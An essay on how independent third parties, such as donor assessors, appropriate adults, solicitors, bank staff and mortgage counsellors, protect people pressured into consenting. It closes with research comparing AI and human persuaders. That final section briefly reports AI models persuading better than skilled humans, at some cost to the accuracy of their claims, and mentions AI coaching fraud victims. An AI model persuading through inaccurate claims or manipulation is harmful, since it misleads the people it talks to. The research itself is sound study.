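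Even this safeguard can fail. The Human Tissue Authority's *Board Meeting Conducted in Public* (2023) records that between January and March 2023 a hospital carried out a living donor transplant before it had approval. The authority approved the transplant afterwards, too late to protect the donor, and began an investigation with the hospital.

A requirement for approval can also help a donor who wants to refuse but is afraid to tell her family. If she tells the assessor in private that she does not want to go on, the authority treats her consent as withdrawn. The doctor can then withdraw the referral, and the authority closes the case as "halted" without issuing a decision. Her doctors might tell the family only that she is not a suitable donor.

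A formal refusal is riskier for her. The authority must notify both her and her brother, and he can require it to reconsider. As the regulations are worded, anyone who does this receives a copy of each interview report. This right is fair to a recipient who has done nothing wrong, but a brother who had been pressuring his sister could apparently use it to read what she had told the assessor in private.

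The power to stop a procedure can also make people less open with whoever holds it. A sister determined to give her brother a kidney has a reason to hide her doubts from an assessor, because admitting them could prevent the donation. She could discuss them more freely with an advocate who had no veto. This is a case for having both an advocate who helps the donor think and a separate assessor who judges whether the choice is free. Giving the advocate a veto and changing nothing else would make donors less candid with the advocate.

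### What a low refusal rate means

The Human Tissue Authority's *2024/25 review* (2025) reports 1,115 approvals of living donations for that year, but its headline figures do not include refusals. The Authority's *HTA approves 77 living organ donations in January 2026* (2026) reports 74 kidneys and three liver lobes for that month.

The most useful figure on refusals comes from the first three months of 2023, when the authority assessed several complex cases and declined one. It also referred two possible offences to the police. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows 963 living donors for the year to March 2023, or about 240 a quarter. If the authority refused nobody else in those three months, it refused roughly 0.4 per cent of cases.

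In 2024/25 there were 994 living donors, 121 fewer than the number of approvals. This gap does not explain the missing refusals, because it includes only cases the authority had already approved. Some of the approved donors may have changed their minds or fallen ill, and others would have had their operations after the end of the year. The authority also gives a separate approval when a donor agrees that someone else can have the organ if the intended recipient cannot, so one donor may account for two approvals.

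One can tell very little about how good the assessors are from the refusal rate alone. Leaving aside mistaken refusals, the rate equals the share of referred donors who are under pressure multiplied by the assessors' chance of noticing. A rate of 0.4 per cent could mean that 0.4 per cent of donors were under pressure and the assessors noticed every case, or that 4 per cent were under pressure and the assessors noticed one case in ten.

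Assessors may be approving cases with little scrutiny. *Living Organ Donation (LOD) update* (Porter and Chohan, 2023) reports that the authority's staff planned compulsory refresher training to remind existing assessors of their role, with more emphasis on probing for signs of trafficking. This followed the Ekweremadu case, which produced the first UK convictions for trafficking a person for organ donation. Staff had also reviewed cases with certain features from the previous five years and found room for improvement but no systemic weakness. That is mildly reassuring, although a review of the authority's own files would not necessarily uncover a donor who had lied convincingly. Staff do, however, pause cases to ask for more information more often than they halt them, so they evidently do more than sign forms.

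Unsuitable donors may also withdraw before anyone has to refuse them. By the time of the interview, a donor has had medical tests, conversations with the transplant team, and several chances to drop out. Donors who withdraw at the interview count as halted cases, so the safeguard may work without producing a refusal. The procedure is designed to let people withdraw quietly, which probably explains much of the low refusal rate.

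The interview may instead deter people who have bought a kidney from using a British hospital, because the donor will speak to an assessor alone. The buyer might then go abroad, in which case the rule protects the hospital's reputation more than it protects the donor. Since April 2024, clinicians have had to tell the authority about patients who receive a transplant overseas and about suspected transplant crimes. The authority received about 3.5 reports a month in the first year, but some of these transplants were presumably lawful, and there are no earlier figures under the same rules for comparison.

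These explanations can all be partly true. They would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Assessors miss pressure | Actors playing pressured donors get through; real donors say in confidential interviews a year later that they had felt forced |
| Unsuitable donors leave earlier | Hospital records show many withdrawals before referral, and halted cases often give pressure or doubt as the reason |
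| The interview deters people | Suspicious referrals fall after the rules tighten, by more than they do in similar countries that have not changed theirs |

Deterrence would be the hardest to measure, because people who are deterred never appear in the records. The confidential interviews would be the most valuable, though some donors might still not admit to pressure from a relative they see every day.

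The Human Tissue Authority could start by publishing yearly totals of halted cases by reason, next to approvals and refusals. This should take little extra work, because its policy already requires staff to record why they halted each case. At present, its main published target for this work is speed. Its *HTA Performance Report* (2025) lists a planned project on living donation approvals, expected to run into 2028/29. That project would be a good opportunity to begin measuring whether the interviews find anything.

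## How third parties lose their independence

A kidney donor's assessor must be unconnected with the donor and recipient, which rules out a cousin or a family friend. Most other threats to a third party's independence depend on who chooses them, who pays them, who controls their access to the person and to information, and who they will have to work with afterwards.

### Volunteers, donor advocates and research advocates

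| | Volunteer appropriate adult (England and Wales) | Donor advocate employed by a hospital (US) | Research subject advocate employed by a university (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The police decide whether to call anyone; a local scheme decides whom to send | The transplant hospital | The research centre |
| Who pays? | Nobody pays a wage; the scheme depends on local funding | The hospital | The centre, out of its research budget |
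| Who controls access and information? | The police | The hospital, though only the donor can describe pressure at home | Mostly the researchers |
| Whom do they see again? | The same custody officers | The same hospital colleagues | The same researchers |

Money compromises volunteers less than it does other third parties, but almost everything else about their position weakens their independence. Officers let them into the building, decide how much evidence to disclose and can remove anyone they consider obstructive. Dehaghani adds that appropriate adults depend on the police for their own safety, so they have to stay on good terms with them. This dependence can affect how volunteers act even if no officer threatens them. A volunteer who will be back at the station in a few days, and will probably never see the suspect again, has a reason to let a leading question pass.

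Federal rules keep the donor advocate out of routine transplant work, which helps protect the advocate's independence. However, the hospital still appoints and pays the advocate, whose objection could stop it from performing a transplant. The early research subject advocates were in a weaker position, because they answered to the person who headed the centre's grant and could hardly help researchers plan studies without the researchers' goodwill. An advocate who reports to someone outside the research team is better placed to stay independent, even if the same institution pays both.

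Of the four, payment is probably the weakest sign that a third party has lost independence. The state pays both the detective and the suspect's legal aid lawyer, but the lawyer can still oppose the detective because the police do not decide whether the lawyer gets more work. Repeated contact is harder to deal with because it is also how a third party learns the job. Schemes could move volunteers between police stations, but the volunteers would then know each station less well.

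The evidence from police interviews does not perfectly fit this argument from incentives. If volunteers kept quiet mainly to stay on good terms with officers, parents should be more willing to speak up, because most of them will never need those officers' goodwill again. But in the University of Nottingham's interviews with children, neither parents nor adults from outside the family challenged an unfair question. Both groups may have stayed silent because they did not know what they were allowed to do.

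### Relatives

A parent is independent of the police but has a stake in what the child says. The parent has to go home with the child, may be ashamed or angry about the offence, or even angry at the victim, and may want the interview to end quickly.

In 1979 the American psychologists Thomas Grisso and Melissa Ring reported that most parents gave their children no advice about whether to talk to the police, and that those who did more often recommended talking than silence. The recent English interviews look similar. In the Nottingham sample, twice as many relatives helped the police as helped the child, though the numbers are small. In *Can – and should – lawyers be considered 'appropriate' appropriate adults?*, Dehaghani and Newman (2019) review older research in which relatives were ill-prepared, inactive, combative or too emotionally involved.

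English courts have found some relatives unsuitable. In *DPP v Blake*, the police called a girl's estranged father although she had wanted her social worker. The courts excluded her confession, holding that an appropriate adult should be someone with whom the young person has some empathy. In *Morse*, the adult was unsuitable because they were vulnerable too. In *Jefferson*, however, the Court of Appeal accepted a father as an appropriate adult even though he had joined in the questioning and contradicted his son. It is hard to see how he protected the boy. The judges seem to have thought that urging a child to tell the truth is simply good parenting. That may be so, but it leaves the child with nobody in the room to help him decide whether to speak.

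Under the current Code C, police should not use an estranged parent if the child "expressly and specifically" objects. The child therefore has to reject a parent in front of a police officer, possibly when the parent is already on the way. An officer could make this easier by asking every child in private who they would like to come.

There is also a good case for relatives. A mother may know that her son says yes to any question he can't follow, or that he goes quiet just before he panics, which a volunteer who met him ten minutes ago can't know. Dehaghani and Newman cite research by Jessiman and Cameron in which people who had used the service wanted someone they could trust and who understood their particular needs. Social workers have more training, but they may avoid conflict with the police, and some suspects regard them as part of the system.

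Relatives are also quick to find and cost the police nothing. This helps a child waiting in a cell, but it also gives officers a reason to overlook doubts about a particular parent.

### Lawyers as substitutes

A lawyer does much better on the four questions. The suspect can choose one or take whoever is on duty, the police do not pay, the two can talk privately under legal privilege, and the lawyer may openly challenge the questioning. Readers may reasonably ask why a suspect with a lawyer also needs an appropriate adult.

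Until 1991 a solicitor could also act as a suspect's appropriate adult. Code C has forbidden this since then, but Dehaghani and Newman argue that the courts have permitted it again. They compare two appeals. Aspinall, who had schizophrenia, had only a brief conversation with a duty solicitor before the police interviewed him without an appropriate adult. The Court of Appeal considered that the lack of legal advice had made the breach worse, and allowed his appeal. In *Lewis*, the court treated a solicitor as enough protection and called the two roles "very similar", though it accepted that the solicitor might have no experience of helping people with a mental handicap.

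Dehaghani and Newman combined two pieces of fieldwork. Dehaghani studied 31 custody officers in two English cities through observation and interviews. Newman spent a year inside the three largest criminal legal aid firms in another city and interviewed 29 lawyers. The officers were mainly concerned with the evidence, so they have less reason to call anyone else when a lawyer's presence makes it safe to use in court. The lawyers had some of the qualities an appropriate adult needs, but Dehaghani and Newman judged them ill-equipped to deal with a client's vulnerability and concluded that they should never replace an appropriate adult.

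That seems right, partly because a suspect can misunderstand his own lawyer, as James, the 17-year-old who had stolen a can of beer, apparently did. A lawyer is badly placed to notice that her client has misunderstood her advice, and if she is also the appropriate adult, nobody else is there to notice.

### The Ekweremadu case

Even a third party with no tie to either side can be helpless if the asker controls the information. Sonia Ekweremadu, the daughter of a wealthy Nigerian senator, needed a kidney. In March 2023 a jury convicted her father, Ike, her mother, Beatrice, and a doctor, Obinna Obeta, of conspiring to bring a man to London to exploit him for his kidney. Semafor's *Nigerian senator sentenced to nine years over UK organ harvesting plot* reports that Sonia was acquitted. The judge, Johnson (2023), set out the facts in *R v Obeta and others* when he sentenced the three.

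The man, whom the judge called C, was 21 and earned about £7 a day selling phone accessories from a wheelbarrow in Lagos. Obeta got him a visa by claiming that he was Sonia's cousin, and obtained a fabricated affidavit to support the claim. The conspirators told the immigration authorities about the planned transplant. The Metropolitan Police (2023) quoted a visa application stating that the senator was sponsoring C's treatment so that C could donate an organ to Sonia at the Royal Free Hospital. But the conspirators lied about why C would donate. He had never met Sonia and had not agreed to give her a kidney out of kindness, and the senator had paid a fee of 3.5 million naira.

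Obeta had used the same story before. He received a kidney at the Royal Free in 2021 from a donor he falsely described as his cousin, and the clinicians and the Human Tissue Authority's independent assessors believed him. Johnson made no finding on whether Obeta had exploited that donor, but found that he had learned from the experience how to get a coached donor and a false affidavit through the system. The assessors may have been impartial, but they still had to rely on the people in front of them for much of what they knew.

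C also had an interpreter, who worked for the Royal Free. According to Johnson, the evidence suggested that the interpreter had entered into a corrupt relationship with the conspirators and agreed to help with "coaching the boy", and that the senator had been instrumental in this. The sentencing remarks do not mention any payment to the interpreter. If only the interpreter understands both sides, a doctor or assessor who talks to the donor without anyone else present still has to rely on the interpreter. This applies even to a hospital interpreter, who would normally seem a safer choice than one the family brought along. A second interpreter, chosen at short notice from outside the hospital, could check a recording of the interview.

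The hospital refused the transplant, although its clinicians still believed that C and Sonia were cousins. They were worried about the risk to C because of his age and ethnicity, and after interviewing him they thought he was not mature or motivated enough to donate. Other signs pointed to trafficking. There was little evidence that C and Sonia were related, C clearly did not understand the process, and his reaction when he learned he was there to discuss donating a kidney should have raised concern. Nobody told the police or the hospital's safeguarding team.

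The refusal prevented the operation in London but left C with the people who had brought him. A kidney specialist and another man later examined him where he was staying, and he came to believe he would have to go back to Nigeria for the transplant. He ran away in May 2022, slept rough for two nights and walked into Staines police station, where an enquiry officer and a detective listened carefully and realised he might be a trafficking victim. Meanwhile, the senator and Obeta had started looking for another donor. Ordinary medical caution had protected C from surgery at the Royal Free, and the case gives little reason to think an independent assessor would have discovered the plot.

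### A certificate that protects the bank

In the law on family guarantees, the party seeking consent can benefit from the third party even if the person asked does not. Suppose a bank will lend to a man's business only if his wife puts up her share of their home as security. If she later shows that he improperly used his influence over her (undue influence), a court may release her from the guarantee. To reduce this risk, the bank wants her to see a solicitor first.

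The House of Lords in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) decided eight cases of this kind together. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, set out what a bank should do whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts. The same steps apply to other guarantees outside business, such as a daughter's for her father. The bank must:

- write to the wife directly, ask her to name a solicitor, and explain that the solicitor's confirmation is meant to stop her disputing the guarantee later;
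- send the solicitor the financial details, including what the husband already owes;
- pass on any suspicion that he has misled or pressured her;
- wait for the solicitor's written confirmation before going ahead.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. He must tell her that the choice is hers, and ask whether she wants to proceed or would like him to negotiate better terms. If he thinks the deal is bad for her, he should say so, but he can't veto it. He should refuse to act only if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

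The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) widened the Etridge protocol. According to *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, by the law firm Linklaters, lenders must now also make sure a joint borrower gets independent advice if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial loan is for the other borrower's sole benefit.

Once the bank has the solicitor's confirmation, it can normally assume that he did his job. If he did it badly, the wife can sue him, but the bank can still take the house unless it knew, or should have realised, that she had not received proper advice. Even excellent advice may make no difference because, as Lord Nicholls accepted, someone can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under another person's influence. He did not want solicitors to certify that a wife was free of such influence,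 because they could not reliably find out and most wives would resent the questions. The confirmation therefore covers the wife's understanding, although the danger is often that she understands but doesn't dare refuse.

The wives' lawyers called the existing system a charade. Lord Hobhouse, another of the judges, partly agreed, writing that a solicitor's involvement had too often been a formality or had merely reinforced the husband's wishes. He quoted a lecture that used an Australian judge's phrase, "ritual reliance on the provision of legal advice". One of the wives, Mrs Wallace, said she had spent at most three or four minutes with a solicitor, who was acting for the bank. Lord Hobhouse nevertheless supported the new steps and expected them to replace this fiction with real advice. Auchmuty, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, an alternative judgment written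 from a feminist perspective, stresses that undue influence "happens a lot", whereas Lord Nicholls had presumed that only a small minority of wives were being wronged.

In *Commerce over care* (Rowan, 2025), 22 solicitors described how they give this advice. Seventeen worked through a checklist from the lender. Fifteen said it was not their job to judge whether the client should go ahead, although Lord Nicholls expected a solicitor who thought the deal unwise to advise against it. Only two had ever done so. Rowan also asked 12 of them what they would do if a colleague saw the client leave the building in tears with her husband after signing. Seven said they would probably still send the bank its confirmation without contacting her, and one suggested that the tears might be due to hay fever.

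The interviews date from 2018, and nearly all the solicitors were commercial lawyers, most of them working near Birmingham. Rowan approached 237 solicitors to find these 22, so the percentages may not hold for the profession. But the accounts are unflattering, and the solicitors had little reason to make themselves sound worse than they were.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it at least forces a private meeting. In an earlier case, *O'Brien*, the House of Lords had wanted the banks themselves to meet the wife alone. Banks refused, partly because they feared that customers would later claim a manager had promised them something. In a private meeting with a solicitor, a wife may say things she won't say in front of her husband. One of Rowan's solicitors recalled a woman who was very keen while her husband was there but, once in another room, asked lots of questions about what could go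 wrong. The meeting had revealed her doubts, but he signed the certificate anyway because she hadn't said that she didn't want to do it. He also told Rowan that he always reassures husbands he won't talk their wives out of it.

His reassurance makes sense in light of the four questions. The wife names the solicitor, but he may already be her husband's. Lord Nicholls expected the husband to pay, and the bank needs the husband's permission to share his financial details. The solicitor can hope for more work from the husband or the lender, but probably not from the wife. Lord Nicholls allowed couples to share a solicitor because a separate one would cost more and some wives would prefer a lawyer they knew. Yet by December 1988, National Westminster Bank's instructions already required managers to make sure that the solicitor witnessing the wife's signature was not also acting for the borrower,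 though another partner in the same firm could witness it. Lord Hobhouse quoted them as proof that banks could do more than the new rules required.

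## How an ally, privacy and delay reduce pressure to agree

Before the woman asked her solicitor so many questions, she had got away from her husband but had learned nothing new. If she is typical, a third party who knows no more than the asker and argues no better can still help someone by making it less awkward to refuse, taking them out of the asker's sight, or delaying the decision. Psychologists have tested versions of these ideas, mostly on people with much less at stake than a suspect or a patient.

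### One other person who disagrees

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The task was easy, but each participant sat in a group of actors and answered aloud after hearing most of them give the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of the trials in which the group gave a wrong answer.

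Asch then gave participants an ally, an actor who disagreed with the rest. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports that conformity fell by about 80 per cent, which would leave a rate of roughly 7 per cent. Conformity still dropped to 9 per cent when the dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016). So even a volunteer who knows little law might make it easier for a suspect to disagree with an officer, simply by disagreeing out loud.

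An ally who changes sides no longer reduces the pressure to agree. When Asch's dissenter answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, participants started giving wrong answers too. A boy may react similarly when the father he was counting on tells him to be open about what he knows.

Franzen and Mader repeated the basic experiment in Bern in 2021 with 210 people. Participants gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The researchers also asked political questions, which had no correct answer. When the actors wanted trade unions to have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the actors did not. The actors were always unanimous, so the study confirms that groups exert pressure but does not test whether an ally relieves it.

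The pressure also varies. Simply Psychology mentions a 1980 British replication that found almost no conformity. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how psychologists present such findings, points out that about 68 per cent of answers in Asch's critical trials were independent, and that some participants may have doubted their own eyes instead of fearing disapproval. An ally could help with either. Still, a suspect usually faces one or two officers who can keep him in a cell, whereas Asch's participants faced a unanimous group of actors who had no power over them.

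### Two people who refuse

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962, an experimenter acting as the authority told each participant to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, two more actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and the experimenter urged the real participant to continue. Only 4 of 40 went to the maximum.

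*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, with 740 participants, and compared 14 features of the situation. Whether the experimenter gave explicit orders had the strongest effect, followed by the presence of peers who refused. When the experimenter let participants choose the level of shock, 1 of 40 reached the maximum. A consent monitor who gets a researcher to stop pressing and say "it's up to you" may therefore achieve more than one who explains the study again.

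Distance from the experimenter also reduced obedience. When he left the room and told participants to carry on without him, 9 of 40 gave the maximum shock. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, 4 of 20 gave it. This second version is perhaps the closest Milgram came to including a third party with some authority of their own, such as a second doctor who disagrees with the surgeon.

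These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the experimenter often departed from his script and many participants suspected a trick. The experiment also differs from consent, because Milgram's participants were deciding whether to hurt a stranger, whereas a person who consents mostly risks their own interests. And the peers were refusing an order they had received themselves, which an appropriate adult can't do because nobody is asking the adult to confess. A former patient who turned down the same operation would be a closer match to the peers.

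### Following advice one distrusts

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, studied decisions that left the decision-maker worse off. They paired strangers, mostly members of the public in Pittsburgh. In each pair, an adviser recommended one of two lotteries, A or B, and a chooser picked one. Lottery A had better prizes, and nearly everyone preferred it without advice. The adviser usually got a reward only if the chooser took B, and most advisers with this incentive recommended B. In the first five of the six experiments, choosers could see all the prizes, so they could tell that this was bad advice.

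In the first experiment, 53 per cent of choosers who received this advice followed it when the adviser kept quiet about the reward, compared with 81 per cent when the adviser had to disclose it. Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less, but refusing now meant denying the adviser a reward to their face. These choosers were also less pleased with their choice, so they weren't simply being generous. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, adds that refusing after a disclosure can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. A patient might join a trial to avoid insulting her doctor.

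The fifth experiment tested the effect of privacy. Some choosers decided in front of the adviser and could change their minds once the adviser left. Others decided only after the adviser had left. The table shows how many chose B when the adviser recommended it.

| When they chose | Adviser had not disclosed the reward | Adviser had disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
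| The same people, after the adviser left | 28% | 50% |
| In private from the start | 15% | 59% |

Disclosure followed by privacy cut compliance from 88 to 50 per cent. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The experiment provides weaker evidence about delay, because people who had a second chance did not do clearly better than people who had been alone from the start. The adviser's absence may therefore explain the whole improvement. Privacy did not remove the pressure entirely, since about half still took the lottery that hardly anyone wanted.

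Sah and colleagues also tested a warning from a third party. In their fourth experiment, 92 per cent of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the reward in person. When the researchers disclosed it in a written note instead, 72 per cent followed the advice if the adviser knew about the note and 47 per cent if the adviser did not. So a warning seems to work best when the asker is unaware of it, which is a good reason for an appropriate adult to ask for a private word. But 47 per cent is not much lower than the 53 per cent in the first experiment, where choosers had no warning, so the secret note mostly avoided the harm done by open disclosure.

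This is the laboratory study that most resembles a request for consent, because people made a real choice about their own interests in front of someone who wanted them to say yes. The effect was no weaker when the top prize was a $50 voucher instead of a $20 one, but both stakes are small compared with donating a kidney. Sah and colleagues expect more pressure in a continuing relationship, such as between patient and doctor. The results probably apply less well to police interviews, because few suspects want to help the detective.

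### The Illinois mortgage counsellors

To curb predatory lending, Illinois lawmakers required some mortgage applicants in ten Chicago zip codes to have a third-party counsellor review the lender's offer from September 2006. Whether applicants had to attend depended on their credit score, which runs from 300 to 850 (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014, *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling*).

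| Credit score | When the applicant had to see a counsellor |
|---|---|
| 620 or below | Always |
| 621 to 650 | For a risky loan, such as an interest-only loan or one without proof of income, and for any loan in the row below |
| Above 650 | Only if the debt could grow, the loan had a penalty for early repayment, or closing costs were above 5 per cent |

The law applied only to state-licensed lenders, which had to pay $300 for each session. The counsellor spent one or two hours checking the applicant's income and spending, explaining the offer and recording any concerns in a state database. The applicant could ignore the advice. Counsellors saw about 1,200 people in 20 weeks. They told about half of these applicants that they could not afford the loan or could barely afford it, and found signs of fraud in 9 per cent of cases.

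The advice changed little, and the law had most effect on people who never met a counsellor. Applicants with low scores had to attend the session, and they took much the same kinds of loan as before. Applicants with higher scores could avoid it by choosing a safer loan, and many did. *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (2020), the published version of the research, reports that this group became 10 to 40 per cent less likely to take risky contracts.

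The counsellors' warnings had some basis. In a sample of 121 loans, those that counsellors had flagged as predatory but borrowers took anyway had a delinquency rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the others after 18 months. Some applicants did listen to the counsellors. In 191 recorded sessions at one agency, 19 per cent of applicants abandoned the offer, and they did so more often when the counsellor had called it unaffordable or fraudulent. However, some would have dropped out without a counsellor, and in the wider data borrowers did not turn down offers more often than before.

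Many sessions came too late, a few days before the loan was due to close, when the applicant might already need the money for other debts. A pause is supposed to make it easier to say no, but anyone who went to a different lender for a better offer had to sit through another session, which meant more delay.

Lenders reacted much more strongly than borrowers. *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) found that applications to state-licensed lenders fell by 51 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in similar parts of the city, and that new loans from these lenders fell by 61 per cent. Of the 89 such lenders active before the law, 46 kept lending. Among their borrowers with low credit scores, the share who defaulted within 18 months fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 27 per cent. This improvement disappeared when the analysis covered only lenders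 that had stayed, so essentially all of the measurable fall in defaults came from lenders leaving the area, and none from the advice. *Steering clear of risky mortgages*, a summary by the American Economic Association (2020), adds that the counselled group's lower default rate had vanished after about 18 months.

Some lenders probably left partly to avoid scrutiny, since those that left had made riskier loans. Police officers may similarly question more gently in front of an appropriate adult. But lenders could also lose their right to foreclose over a clerical error under the new law, and some may have left to make the law look bad. People who would have repaid their loans also lost access to credit. Community groups objected that about four in five residents of the chosen area were Hispanic or African American, and the state suspended the scheme in January 2007.

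### Stopping a payment to a fraudster

Unlike a mortgage applicant, who may have doubts about the lender, a fraud victim often trusts the fraudster completely. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves, perhaps by posing as a police officer or a lover. The criminal may have been talking to the victim for weeks before the victim reaches the bank. The cashier is therefore the closest human example of a third party who has to deal with someone who has already been persuaded.

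British banks train branch staff to spot the signs of such a fraud and call the police, who send someone to the branch. This scheme, the Banking Protocol, began in October 2016. Action Fraud's *100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme* gives early totals of 16,462 emergency calls and 664 arrests, with an average of £6,077 saved per call. The scheme stopped £54.7 million of transfers in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. Victims lost £459.7 million to this type of fraud that year.

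If every stopped payment would otherwise have been permanently lost to a criminal, the scheme prevented about a tenth of the losses. The real share may be lower, because a customer who still believes the fraudster can go home and pay another way. The scheme also depends on someone seeing the customer in person. Which? reported that efforts to extend it to telephone banking appeared to have stalled.

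Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer and need time to look into it. Banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next working day. Cooling-off periods usually leave the decision with the customer, but a bank can impose this delay even if the customer insists on paying.

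Banks also have a financial reason to use this power, because rules from the same month require them to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 each. UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the losses these rules covered in the first year. Seers reported for Reuters that losses from this type of fraud still rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. Losses could have risen further without delays, but the national total doesn't measure how many held payments customers later cancelled. It also leaves out false alarms, such as when a bank holds a genuine deposit and the buyer misses the deadline on a house.

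### When the asker has coached the person

Fraudsters know that a cashier may ask questions, so they often give the victim answers in advance, such as that the money is for building work or a gift to a nephew. They may add that the bank's staff are under investigation and that the victim must not trust them. The victim then lies to the cashier because he believes that lying will protect his savings.

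This weakens each method that worked in the laboratory. Taking the victim into a side room does little good if he tells the same story there. He may see the cashier as an enemy instead of an ally. If the bank holds the payment for four days, the fraudster can phone him every day. The persuasion may also take longer than a few days to wear off, especially if it came from an AI whose effects take months to fade.

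A check can fail even when the victim tells no cover story. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2023, fraudsters had convinced a couple that they needed to move £700,000 abroad to keep it safe. The wife gave the instructions in person at a branch. When the bank phoned to check that she wanted to go ahead, she truthfully said yes, so the question could not have uncovered the fraud.

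Coaching worked for Obinna Obeta's transplant, but it is harder to tell how often it succeeds at the bank. If a customer's story satisfies the cashier, no emergency call is made, so the Banking Protocol's totals cover the victims who were easier to spot. A guest article published by UK Finance (2026) in July warns that criminals are "becoming more skilled at avoiding scrutiny", but this general remark doesn't measure coaching.

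A third party who suspects coaching should rely less on what the person says. If a bank customer says the money is for building work, the cashier can ask to see the estimate and phone the builder on a number from an independent directory. If a donor says he is the patient's cousin, an assessor can look for relatives other than those the patient's family put forward. Unrehearsed questions may also help, as they seem to have done when doctors interviewed the young man in the Ekweremadu case.

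## Whether a human third party can keep up with an AI persuader

An AI system can talk to many people at once, at any hour, for as long as they keep replying, whereas a human fraudster coaching a victim over the phone gets tired and has other people to call. If the AI is also more persuasive than a human, a volunteer or relative might seem to have little chance of protecting anyone from it. Researchers have compared AI with human persuaders for several years, and recent studies have mostly found AI more persuasive.

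### Earlier comparisons

In early 2025 it was still unclear whether AI or humans were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that had appeared by May of that year, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no overall difference between the two. Most of the studies used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families, and in four of the seven, people read a single message instead of holding a conversation.

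One of the seven, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), already favoured the AI. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 45.7 per cent of the time after chatting with the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 35.4 per cent after chatting with a human. But the AI's influence faded over the quiz, while the humans' did not.

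Older AI did clearly worse than humans on the telephone. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The AI dated from around 2021. After a month, borrowers left to the AI had repaid about 9 percentage points less of the overdue sum than similar borrowers passed to humans. That technology is long out of date, but the borrowers were giving up real money, which is rare in this research.

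The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what makes AI persuasive in experiments with 19 models and over 76,000 people. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

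### Against debaters and fundraisers

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

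The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
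| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far they had shifted each person's views in earlier conversations, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

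The coaching helped a little more than the table suggests, because the 4.6-point gap is measured against the AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI's results in the same experiment, the debaters' gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. But their scores rose by only about one point, which could be chance. No individual human beat the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

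A few points on a 100-point scale were enough to make many people switch sides. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

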